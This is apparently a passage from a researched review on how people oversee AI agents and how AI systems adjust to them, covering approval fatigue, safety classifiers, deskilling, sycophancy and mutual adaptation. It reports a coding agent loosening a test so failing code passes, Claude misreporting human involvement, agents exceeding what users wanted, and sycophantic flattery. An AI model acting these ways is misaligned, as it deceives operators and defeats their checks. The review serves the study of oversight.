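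Anthropic also studied customers who build their own agents on its models. Humans had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Supervising each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, but this leaves people least involved in the work that is hardest to follow.

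This is good evidence that people supervise an agent differently as they get used to it, but weak evidence about whether they supervise it well. A count of interruptions doesn't show how many prevented harm, or how many harmful actions went uninterrupted.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying close attention to requests after approving many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term and reports that users accept 93% of the agent's permission prompts, without giving a sample or a method. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Neither figure establishes fatigue, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

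A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who notices. Anthropic reports such an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

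Fatigue could explain the drop in attention, but so could learning. An operator who has seen 50 harmless requests has reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. If one request in a thousand is dangerous and each takes half a minute to read properly, she would spend more than eight hours reading, on average, for each dangerous request. Her attention might therefore fall even if she weren't tired, and rest would not restore it.

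Tiredness also can't explain why the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands early on. Perhaps people who supervise agents rely on shortcuts from the beginning. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This last assumption would have misled the engineer who approved the loosened test, since the agent had changed the test.

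The experiment's testers were not protecting their own work, which may have made them careless, and those who got through 50 prompts before the dangerous one may have been faster to click from the start. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most permission prompts in its product with an automated check. Even so, with a detection rate of only 13.6%, the testers would have to be extremely unrepresentative for ordinary users to be doing well.

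The obvious remedy is to ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the case for treating a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. In its example, one safeguard asks the reviewer five times and she reads each request carefully. A stricter safeguard asks about everything, and by the three-hundredth harmless request she is clicking by habit, so the malicious one gets through. The stricter safeguard is less safe. The general relation is

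share of dangerous actions stopped = share that reach the operator × share of those she stops.

Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of the trade-off. An operator who reviews every action stops about 5% of the dangerous ones once she has seen 50. If a filter sends her only a few requests and she stays as alert as the testers were early on, she stops 17% of the dangerous ones that reach her. She then stops more overall with the filter than without it, as long as it passes on more than 29% of the dangerous actions (0.05 / 0.17). But even a perfect filter would raise the total only to 17%, unless she read more carefully because she knew each request had already looked suspicious. She might well do so, but the experiment didn't test this.

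Where a system asks for approval may matter as much as how often it asks. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. People evidently think about the plans, but they may reject one because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a related arrangement called batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and the operator then sees all the changes together. In the engineer's case, a batch would have put the loosened test next to the program that the agent had failed to repair, making the connection easier to see.

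Anthropic has tested one remedy, giving the routine decisions to an automated check. The check is a classifier model that is given the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers blocked only six that the classifier had allowed. Using both would have raised the total to just under 90%, so almost all of the gain came from replacing the human reviewer rather than assisting her.

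That comparison makes the classifier look better than it is, because the commands were clearly dangerous. In an earlier evaluation on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted, the classifier missed 17%. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic says the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, but the testers' results raise the question of how many people review carefully.

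Many users have found ways to avoid permission prompts. In June 2026, Anthropic found that about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without asking, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. For these users, the realistic alternative to an automated check was often no check.

### Losing the skill to take over

Fewer prompts can save an operator's attention, but they also give her less to do. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is a problem. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But skill deteriorates without use, and people more easily recall knowledge they use often, so the operator gets worse at the job during the long periods when the machine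 is doing it. When she does take over, something has usually gone wrong, so she needs more skill than the ordinary work required.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was also difficult because an operator who can't keep up with a machine's decisions can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which requires a good understanding of the work. She thought the first operators of automated plants had this understanding because they had once run the plants by hand, but that their successors would not.

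Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". In an experiment that lends this some support, the psychologist Nicolas Spatola found that relying on an AI system impaired people's later detection of errors. The engineer's forty easy approvals led her to skip the loosened test. If Spatola's finding holds for coding, they may also have made her less likely to spot the fault had she read the test.

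The best-known evidence of skill loss outside the laboratory comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and software can highlight possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it. They compared examinations done without AI by 19 doctors at four Polish centres in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the proportion of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

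The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The 95% confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been. In comments published by The Hospitalist, the researchers said that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and that detection fell among most of them.

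The study could not separate the effect of the software from other changes over the same six months, such as a different mix of patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also pointed out to the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, and that the faster pace might have led doctors to miss more growths even if they had lost no skill.

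A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using the software, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate had changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

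The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the software is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a moderate decline. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12.

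The Polish study more closely matches the situation of an operator who uses an AI system every day and must occasionally work without it. Neither study planted errors in the software's output, so neither measured oversight directly. But a doctor can notice a growth that the software missed only by finding it herself, and that ability declined in the Polish study.

The usual remedy for skill loss is unaided practice. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or time on a simulator where that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues similarly want people to do their underlying task regularly without AI. Neither tested a schedule. In the Polish data, 648 of the 1,382 examinations (47%) after the software was introduced were done without it. If AI did cause the fall in detection, doing almost half the work unaided was not enough to prevent it.

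Practice might work better with feedback. A doctor who misses a growth in an ordinary examination usually doesn't find out, so the Polish doctors had little feedback to learn from. An engineer could review code containing known faults without the agent's help, then check which ones she missed. The Norwegian result suggests that longer breaks from AI might restore skill better than alternating from one task to the next, although the trial didn't compare them.

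### Changing the interface

Reviewing a machine's output can also be so dull that people stop wanting to do it well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of student tests. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know their role, understand how the system reached its marks, contribute something meaningful and talk to other reviewers. The researchers drew on these wishes and the psychology of job design to produce twelve considerations for designing interfaces.

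In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) then tried some of these ideas in a real job. For three months they followed eight tutors on a university statistics course, who had to review at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors called the work tedious and couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. In the ninth week the researchers introduced six changes. Tutors could now choose which conversations to review, save them for later, discuss them with other tutors, message students and receive comments on their own reviews. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions in response to the tutors' criticisms.

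Tutors liked choosing their conversations, which made the work less monotonous, and they liked discussing them with each other. In questionnaires, seven of the eight reported a greater sense of mastery than before the changes, and the eighth reported no difference. But all except one rated the work as no more sociable, or less so, even though several praised the new discussion page. The tutors got all the changes at once and used them for only about three weeks, with no comparison group, so it is hard to tell which changes helped or whether the benefit would last. The study also did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught. Motivated reviewers probably catch more errors, but a pleasant review page could also make no difference to how many they catch.

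The evidence is better for interfaces that make people think before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared such designs, including one that required participants to make their own decision first, with designs that only explained the AI system's recommendation. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations with the designs that made them think, but liked those designs less. For the coding agent, the equivalent would be to ask the engineer which files ought to change before showing her the edit. She would have named the broken program, so an edit to the test file would have surprised her. Nobody knows whether she would still answer carefully at the fortieth edit, because the experiment was too short to show habits forming over weeks.

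The tutors' most persistent complaint was that they still doubted their reviews made any difference. A better interface couldn't fix this complaint, and they had good reason for it, because their criticisms had changed the assistant only once in three months.

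## How do AI systems adjust to their operators, and does that count as regulation?

The statistics tutors' criticisms changed the learning assistant only when the researchers rewrote its instructions. Most AI systems also adjust to people more directly, and an operator can see or undo some of these adjustments much more easily than others.

| Route | Signal | What changes | How long it lasts | Can the operator see or reverse it? |
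|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the conversation | The text of the session | The model's next outputs | Until the session ends | She sees the text but not how much it mattered; a new session clears it |
| Stored memory and settings | Saved instructions, and notes on earlier sessions | The text the model starts each session with | Until someone deletes it | Yes, if the product shows her the notes |
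| Retraining on feedback | Ratings, comparisons and example answers from many people | The model's parameters | Until the developer replaces that version | No, though she may be able to switch models |
| Adaptive automation | Her estimated workload or state | How much of the task the machine does | Often only minutes | She sees the help but perhaps not the estimate; reversing it takes an override |

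### Giving way in conversation

During a session, whatever the operator types becomes part of the model's input, including her mistakes. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured how far a remark from the user moves a model that already has an answer. They put multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of openly published models, covering successive stages of training. Each question appeared with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each option. They then calculated

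gap = ln(probability of the model's own answer / probability of the suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it.

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push, meaning the amount by which the suggestion shrinks the gap between the two answers, is at least as large as the initial gap. For example, if a model gives 80% to option C and 10% to option B, the gap is the log of their ratio, ln 8, or about 2.1. If the user suggests B and the probabilities change to 50% and 40%, the gap falls to 0.2. The push is then 1.9, and the model still answers C. If it had started at 60% and 20%, a gap of 1.1, the same push would have made it switch to B. A model that rarely changes its answers may therefore be as open to influence as one that often does, but more confident to begin with.

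A base model has learned only to predict text, and developers then train it further to act as an assistant. Every base model in the study gave weight to claims in the question, and gave more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable source's. This is reasonable, since professors are more often right. The assistants also gave way without such a reason. When the researchers replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the base models mostly kept their answers, while every assistant version dropped them more often than its base model did. When the objection named an alternative, most assistants gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when they are wrong.

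If the engineer had asked her coding agent whether it was right to loosen the test, its answer would have been useful only if it backed down more readily when it was less sure. An agent like these assistants would probably have backed down however sure it was, responding to her objection whether or not there was an error. The models in the study were small (7 to 8 billion parameters) and only had to choose a letter, so a large coding agent may back down less often. Earlier studies cited by Yao and colleagues found that chat models dropped correct answers under such challenges 10% to 80% of the time, depending on the model and the wording.

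Operators may not notice these adjustments. In *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (Gulay, Picco and colleagues, 2025), 22 qualitative researchers worked with AI systems and then discussed the experience. One said the system "adapts to what you want it to be". Participants' descriptions of how they related to the system often differed from what they did in their chats, and they mostly didn't notice the difference. An engineer's own account of how she and her agent adjust to each other is therefore weak evidence that they do.

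### Remembering the operator

Some assistants keep instructions that a user saves, as the engineer did, and also write their own notes about the user from earlier conversations. Gutoreva and colleagues expect personalisation to go further, with systems learning each user's preferences and ways of reasoning. They call such a system a "trajectory-dependent cognitive partner", meaning that its help depends on its history with that user.

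Stored information about the user could also give the system more to agree with. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran a test in which a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. The final versions of three open models sided with the user in 92% to 94% of the answers that took a position. A memory feature might add similar text before every question, although the researchers didn't test one.

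Notes can also go out of date. If the engineer saved a note that the payment tests are unreliable, the agent may keep treating them as unreliable after someone fixes them.

### Training on approval

During training, an assistant usually learns first to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and finally to produce the kind of answer that people choose when they compare two. This third stage, preference training, most obviously uses people's approval as the training signal. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for this stage, in which a second model, the reward model, learns to predict people's choices and then scores the assistant's answers.

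*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out how this can go wrong. If people prefer answers that accept the user's premise, the reward model can learn that "agreement is good", and training the assistant to score well then makes it agree more. The standard mathematics of RLHF shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the assistant can either agree with a mistaken user or correct her, and raters prefer the agreeing answer with probability p. If the reward model matches the raters exactly and training runs to completion, then

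odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β),

where β measures how strongly the training penalises departures from the original model. Take an assistant that agrees 20% of the time, with odds of 0.25, and raters who choose agreement 60% of the time, which makes p / (1 − p) equal to 1.5. With β at 1, the odds rise to 0.375, so the assistant agrees 27% of the time. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the assistant agrees about 94% of the time. Raters who lean only slightly towards agreement can thus produce an assistant that nearly always agrees.

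*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of preference data from Anthropic, in which raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. The paper also notes that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

Yang and colleagues dispute that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after each training stage, on three measures of it. After the imitation stage, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On a test of how far models protect a user's self-image, scores rose from 41–53% in the base models to 75–84% after imitation,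 and preference training then changed them by at most four points.

In Yang's study, base models abandoned correct answers at rates of 59% to 78%, which seems to conflict with the finding by Yao and colleagues that base models mostly stood by their answers. The results probably differ because Yang's rebuttals escalated to arguments and citations, while Yao's objection gave no reason. Perhaps base models can be swayed by bad arguments, while a user's displeasure alone is enough to sway assistants.

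Preference training could still matter more in commercial systems, whose developers can collect ratings from far more users. The GPT-4o episode suggests that it can, since *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* mentions reports attributing such failures to overweighting short-term preferences. But if Yang and colleagues are right about the models they tested, much of what looks like adjustment to the operator is not a response to the operator. An agent that learned to agree by imitating a developer's example answers would agree with the engineer regardless of how she and other users had rated it.

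Approval can also be a poor signal even without flattery. The engineer approved the loosened test without reading it. Training the agent's next version on approvals would reward that edit. Training on whether the tests pass would reward it too, because loosening a test makes it pass. A system can even win approval by changing what people want. Assistance games are formal models in which a machine is uncertain about a person's goal and learns about it from her behaviour. They avoid part of the problem by treating approval as evidence of the goal instead of as the goal itself.

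### What agreement does to people

Experiments on personal advice show how far approval and good judgement can diverge. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in the journal *Science*, first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used three sets of material:

- On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often.
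- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act in 47% of cases.

The researchers summarise this by saying that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The figure is apparently in percentage points, since it averages the three results and the human baseline for the Reddit posts was zero. That baseline was zero because the researchers chose posts on which the forum had ruled against the poster, so any model that sometimes disagreed with the forum would score above it. The percentages also exclude answers that took no clear side, which left only 885 answers to the general requests for a typical model. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so newer ones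 may behave differently.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where the forum had ruled against them, but they did not know about the ruling. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an approving or disapproving model for eight turns.

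Participants who received approval rated themselves as more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% after the live chat. They were also less willing to apologise or repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. Yet they rated the approving replies as 9% to 15% better in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the source again. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its approval influenced their judgement just as much. Remembering that an agent is a machine may therefore do little to reduce the influence of its approval on an operator.

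The experiments had no neutral condition because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. No outsiders judged who was right in the real conflicts discussed in the live chats, so some of the people who felt more justified may have had good reason to. The experiments also measured what people intended after a single exchange, not what they did. Even so, in imagined disputes where most outsiders thought the participants were wrong, participants gave better ratings to replies that supported them. A developer who trained on those ratings would teach the model to support people in such disputes.

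### Adjusting to the operator's state

Adaptive automation estimates how well the operator is coping and changes how much it does for her, rather than responding to what she says or approves. Gutoreva and colleagues say that health programmes have the structure of co-regulation when they estimate a person's mental state and offer support when she seems ready for it. They say the same of neurofeedback, in which people see a measure of their own brain activity in real time and learn to change it. This description is fair as far as mutual influence goes, because the person's state and the support alter each other, often within minutes.

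The weak point of a system that adjusts to its operator's state is its estimate of that state. *Human-AI Shared Regulation for Hybrid Intelligence in Learning and Teaching* (Nguyen, 2025) notes that heart rate and the skin's electrical activity reveal more about emotion than about thinking, while eye movements are better evidence of attention. A system for students might suggest a break when these signals indicate frustration, but the same signals can have several causes, and the right response depends on the cause. Similarly, if an engineer approves forty edits quickly, a system might mistake her speed for comfort and ask her even less often. An agent that stops to ask more often on complex tasks, as Claude Code does, avoids this problem by responding to the task instead of the operator's state.

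The same quick approvals could also be a warning. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework, AIRIS, for keeping people in charge of their own reasoning when they work with generative AI. One sign of trouble in AIRIS is a user who moves straight from the system's output to the finished task without evaluating it. The remedy is to make her think, for example by asking her to justify the answer or give counterarguments. Another sign is a user who consults the system before forming her own view, and the remedy is to have her state a prediction first. A teacher or the user could apply these remedies, or software could trigger them automatically. If software did so, the engineer's forty clicks would lead to more questions, whereas the other system would have asked fewer.

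AIRIS is a theory that nobody has yet tested as a whole. Kuhn and colleagues cite some support for its parts. In an experiment by K. Bauer and colleagues, people using a prediction tool over repeated rounds became less likely to override its mistakes. After the tool was gone, they did worse than people who had never had it. Those who happened to see it make mistakes early relied on it less and lost no skill. In another experiment, students learned more when they looked for errors in their own work before getting AI feedback than when the AI found the errors for them. These results support prompting the operator to think, but not necessarily when she is clicking fastest.

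### Is the system a partner in regulation?

A coding agent that shortens its edits after a complaint meets Ashby's modest standard for a regulator. Researchers who study learning set a stricter standard, because they expect co-regulation to come from a more capable partner.

Kuhn and colleagues deny that generative AI can be this kind of partner and call it a "conditional scaffold" instead. It can suggest strategies and prompt reflection, but in their view it cannot adjust its support to a learner's development or take responsibility for the process.

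Kuhn and colleagues' point about development is true of a model that starts every session afresh. But a system that kept a record of a student's mistakes over a year could probably give her less help as she improved. They give no reason this would be impossible, so their point may hold only for current products.

Kuhn and colleagues argue that someone must be answerable for whether a claim is justified, and that an AI system cannot be, however accurate it becomes. This is a good reason not to give an AI system a teacher's authority, but a weaker reason to deny that it takes part in co-regulation in Fogel's sense. Fogel counted Linda, the three-month-old who turned away from her mother, as a partner even though she wasn't responsible for anything. Responsibility matters for the party who guides or judges the other, and in the engineer's case that is supposed to be the engineer.

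Nguyen goes much further than Ashby's standard and makes shared regulation the central process of hybrid intelligence, the combination of human and artificial intelligence. In shared regulation, members of a group set goals, monitor progress and change course together, and Nguyen counts AI systems as members. For example, a system might detect that a group of students has wandered off the task, or draw attention to a quiet member's contribution. Nguyen also expects people and systems to regulate over seconds to years, and wants responsibility to pass gradually to humans as they become more competent.

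Nguyen argues in part that systems trained by reinforcement learning already regulate themselves, since they adjust in response to feedback. This stretches the term, because a student who regulates her own learning decides what she wants to learn, whereas a developer chooses the reward that such a system pursues. If the system helps a group of students reach a goal that only they have set, the students have shared the monitoring with it but not the goal. Nguyen presents no data, so it is also unclear how often students share even the monitoring.

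*Building Regulation Capacity in Human-AI Collaborative Learning* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) suggests that adding an AI agent can make regulation less shared. In an experiment, Zhang and Lin assigned 71 university students, in groups of three, to work with or without an agent that prompted them to explain, plan and monitor but gave no solutions. Groups without the agent mostly regulated their work jointly. Groups with the agent moved towards co-regulation, in which one party guides another. They also gave more directions and paid more attention to obstacles. The two kinds of group performed equally well.

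With only about 24 groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in performance. Groups without the agent also worked in Microsoft Teams while the others used a separate platform, which could account for some of the change. Still, the study is evidence that an AI agent can alter how people regulate their work. It doesn't show that the agent shared the students' goals or that the students changed its behaviour in any lasting way.

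### The asymmetry objection

A more general objection is that real coordination requires both parties to share intentions and adapt at comparable speeds. An operator and an AI system do neither, so on this view they do not co-regulate. Gutoreva and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal and reply that coordination among humans is often asymmetric too, since people routinely contribute different things to a joint task and one may find the other harder to predict. They add that two parties can influence each other continuously on different timescales.

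The reply works well for differences in contribution. A surgeon and an anaesthetist coordinate while doing different jobs, so the engineer and her agent don't need the same abilities to coordinate. The reply also partly works for differences in speed. An apprentice's skills change over months while the master's barely change, yet each responds to the other throughout. An operator and an agent that adapts within the session can also respond to each other while changing at different speeds.

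Gutoreva and colleagues draw on work by Chater and colleagues, who argue that people can arrive at a shared intention by acting on the agreement they would have reached had they negotiated. Working out that agreement requires knowing what each of them wants. An engineer using a coding agent wants a working program, but it is unclear what the agent would want, if anything, so the imagined negotiation may have only one side. Gutoreva and colleagues say that they are concerned with the effects of the interaction and needn't decide whether the system has intentions at all. This position is enough to defend the claim that people and AI systems influence each other, but not to show that they are pursuing the same goal.

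The reply doesn't mention responsibility. Gutoreva and colleagues describe human-AI work in which people keep responsibility for goals and values, so the proposal assumes this asymmetry. One could extend the reply by pointing out that people also coordinate when only one of them is responsible, as a parent does with a small child. But a parent usually understands more than the child and can physically stop the child, whereas the engineer answers for work that she can't fully check. A manager of specialists is more like the engineer, but she can rely partly on their fear of losing their jobs or licences, and an agent has no job or licence to lose.

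The reply also leaves out scale. The human examples involve two people or a small team, as does the engineer's session with her agent, but in retraining she is only one of a great many users. People have similar relationships with governments and national newspapers. Each side influences the other, but one person has too little influence to correct anything, so voters and readers depend on courts, elections and rival newspapers for corrections.

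## What happens when both adjust at once?

When an operator and an AI system both correct an error at the same time, they can make it worse, even if each correction is sensible on its own. Suppose the engineer wants edits of about 40 lines and her coding agent has been writing 50. On Monday evening she adds an instruction to the saved file to make edits nine lines shorter. The agent also keeps its own notes on her complaints, and based on these it cuts another nine lines. On Tuesday the edits are 32 lines long, which is too short, so she asks for longer ones. The agent notes that too, and on Wednesday the edits are about 46 lines long.

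### Two gains on one error

Call the operator's gain a and the system's gain b. The operator's correction is a × error, and the system's is b × error. If both respond to the same error and neither allows for the other's correction, then

next error = (1 − a − b) × present error.

Each round multiplies the error by 1 − a − b. The error shrinks toward zero only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so a + b must be between 0 and 2. A party working alone can have a gain of almost 2 before its corrections stop helping, but when both adjust, their gains must add up to less than 2. The table starts with an error of 10 and gives both parties the same gain.

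| Gain of each | Factor per round | Error when both correct | Error when one corrects alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 10, 2, 0.4, 0.08 | 10, 6, 3.6, 2.16 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 10, −8, 6.4, −5.12 | 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 |
| 1.1 | −1.2 | 10, −12, 14.4, −17.28 | 10, −1, 0.1, −0.01 |

Two cautious parties reduce the error faster together than either would alone. With gains of 0.9 each, they overshoot every round and take eleven rounds to bring the error below 1, which either could do alone in two. With gains of 1.1 each, the error grows without limit, though either alone would remove nearly all of it in one round.

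To remove the whole error in one round, the two gains must add up to 1. The engineer's best gain is therefore 1 − b, so she can't choose it well without knowing how strongly the agent will react.

The model leaves out several things that matter in practice, including turn-taking. If the engineer waits to see the agent's correction before making her own, she corrects only what remains, and the factor becomes (1 − a) × (1 − b). With gains of 1.1 this is 0.01, so an error of 10 falls to 0.1 instead of growing. An engineer and an agent mostly take turns within a session, which protects them. They are more likely to correct the same error at the same time between sessions, when her saved instructions, the agent's notes and a developer's update may all address one complaint.

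Delay has the opposite effect. If each correction responds to the error from one round earlier, the gains must add up to less than 1, instead of less than 2, for the error to die out. If both gains are 0.6, the error without the delay goes from 10 to −2 to 0.4 and soon vanishes. With the delay, an error that has stood at 10 for two rounds goes to −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2 and 19.1, and the swings keep growing. Reaction time limits a pilot's gain in the crossover model for the same reason.

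The model also holds the gains fixed, but people often try harder when a correction fails. If two parties with gains of 0.9 saw the error keep coming back and both raised their gains to 1.1, they would turn a slow recovery into a growing oscillation. Finally, the model assumes that both parties want 40 lines and that nothing limits the error. In practice, an edit can't have fewer than zero lines, and an engineer would eventually switch part of the system off.

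### Pilot-induced oscillation

Pilots meet this problem in pilot-induced oscillation, where a pilot's corrections keep an aircraft swinging instead of settling it. This usually happens because the aircraft responds later or more strongly than she expects. By the time it responds to one correction, she has already made another, and she then has to undo both. She can often stop the oscillation by letting go of the stick. In 1997, a US National Research Council committee chaired by McRuer preferred the name "aircraft-pilot coupling" because the older name suggests that the pilot is to blame.

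The test shuttle *Enterprise* began to oscillate in this way as it landed on 26 October 1977. The pilot, Fred Haise, over-corrected in pitch and then in roll, and the craft bounced on the runway before landing safely. Delays in its control system had contributed. Engineers later added a filter that made the controls less sensitive when the pilot moved the stick rapidly back and forth. The filter adjusts automatically to the pilot, and it works because it offsets the pilot's own adjustments. A filter that made the controls more sensitive would have added to the swings.

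An X-15 rocket plane crashed on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. The crash is sometimes cited as a warning about adaptive controllers. The plane's controller, the MH-96, raised its own gain until the control surfaces began to tremble slightly, then lowered it a little, so that the plane would handle similarly in thin and thick air. According to NASA's account, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls early in the flight, and Adams misread an instrument and let the plane turn sideways to its path. The plane entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin, but the controller had begun an oscillation that kept its gain from falling as the air thickened. The plane pitched more and more violently until it broke up.

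The official record therefore supports a role for the adaptive controller only in the last stage of the accident. The investigators attributed the original loss of control to distraction, the misread instrument and possible vertigo. The final oscillation was between the controller and the aircraft, so the crash is a poor example of a human and a machine adapting against each other. It's better evidence that a rule for adjusting gain can work on many flights and then fail in conditions its designers did not expect.

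### Robots that estimate whether a person will give way

Partners may also have to choose between two ways of doing a job, with no middle position. Suppose two people carry a table through a door and disagree about who should walk backwards. If each independently switches to the other's plan with probability p, they agree afterwards only if exactly one of them switches:

probability of agreeing = 2 × p × (1 − p).

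If an operator and an AI system have picked different options out of two, and each independently switches with probability p, they end up agreeing only when exactly one of them switches. With p at 0.5, they agree half the time. If both are very accommodating, with p at 0.9, they agree only 18% of the time because both usually switch. If both are stubborn, with p at 0.1, they also agree 18% of the time because usually neither switches.

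Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues gave a robot a way to avoid this in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (2016). In their task, a person and a robot turn a table so that one of them faces the door, then carry it out of the room. The researchers assumed that the pair does better if the robot faces the door, because its sensors then point forward, but some people prefer to face the door themselves. The model represents a person's willingness to adapt as a single number, the probability that she will switch to the robot's plan after seeing that it differs from her own. The researchers also assumed that she bases this decision on only the last few steps.

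The robot doesn't know the number at first, so it estimates it from what the person does. Suppose it considers two kinds of person equally likely, one who switches 70% of the time and one who switches 10% of the time. If the person refuses once, the probability that she is the stubborn kind rises from 50% to 75% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3)). After a second refusal, it rises to 90%. The robot then follows her plan, because the researchers expected that a robot that kept insisting would lose her trust. If she seems willing to change, the robot keeps to the better plan until she joins it.

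In the published experiments, pairs worked more effectively with this robot than with one that only adapted to the person, and people trusted it about as much. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024), a review of this research, lists 69 participants for the 2016 study, 170 for a longer version published in 2017, and 51 for a related study with a robot arm that clears a table.

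The experiments support mutual adaptation when designers already know which plan is better, as the designers did here. If the designers were wrong, the robot's rule would lead the most cooperative people to the worse plan. A person's willingness to adapt is also unlikely to be one fixed number. The engineer might accept her agent's layout for a file but reject its criterion for when a test has passed.

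### Interfaces that learn their users

Mutual adaptation is hard to avoid in a brain-machine interface. The decoder, a program that turns recorded brain activity into cursor movements, changes as it collects data. The user's brain activity also changes as she discovers what moves the cursor, so each is adapting to the other while the other changes.

Orsborn, Dangi and colleagues (2012), in *Closed-loop decoder adaptation on intermediate time-scales*, tested a decoder that updated itself every minute or two. It blended each new estimate with the old ones instead of replacing them, in effect keeping its gain low. In 56 sessions, one monkey used it to move a cursor to targets, starting from decoders that barely worked, including some with arbitrary settings. Performance rose from almost no successes a minute to more than eight, in about 13 minutes on average. The monkey kept up its performance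 after the researchers stopped updating the decoder. The result suggests that two learners can settle quickly if one adjusts in small steps, but it comes from a single animal, and most of the improvement may have come from the decoder.

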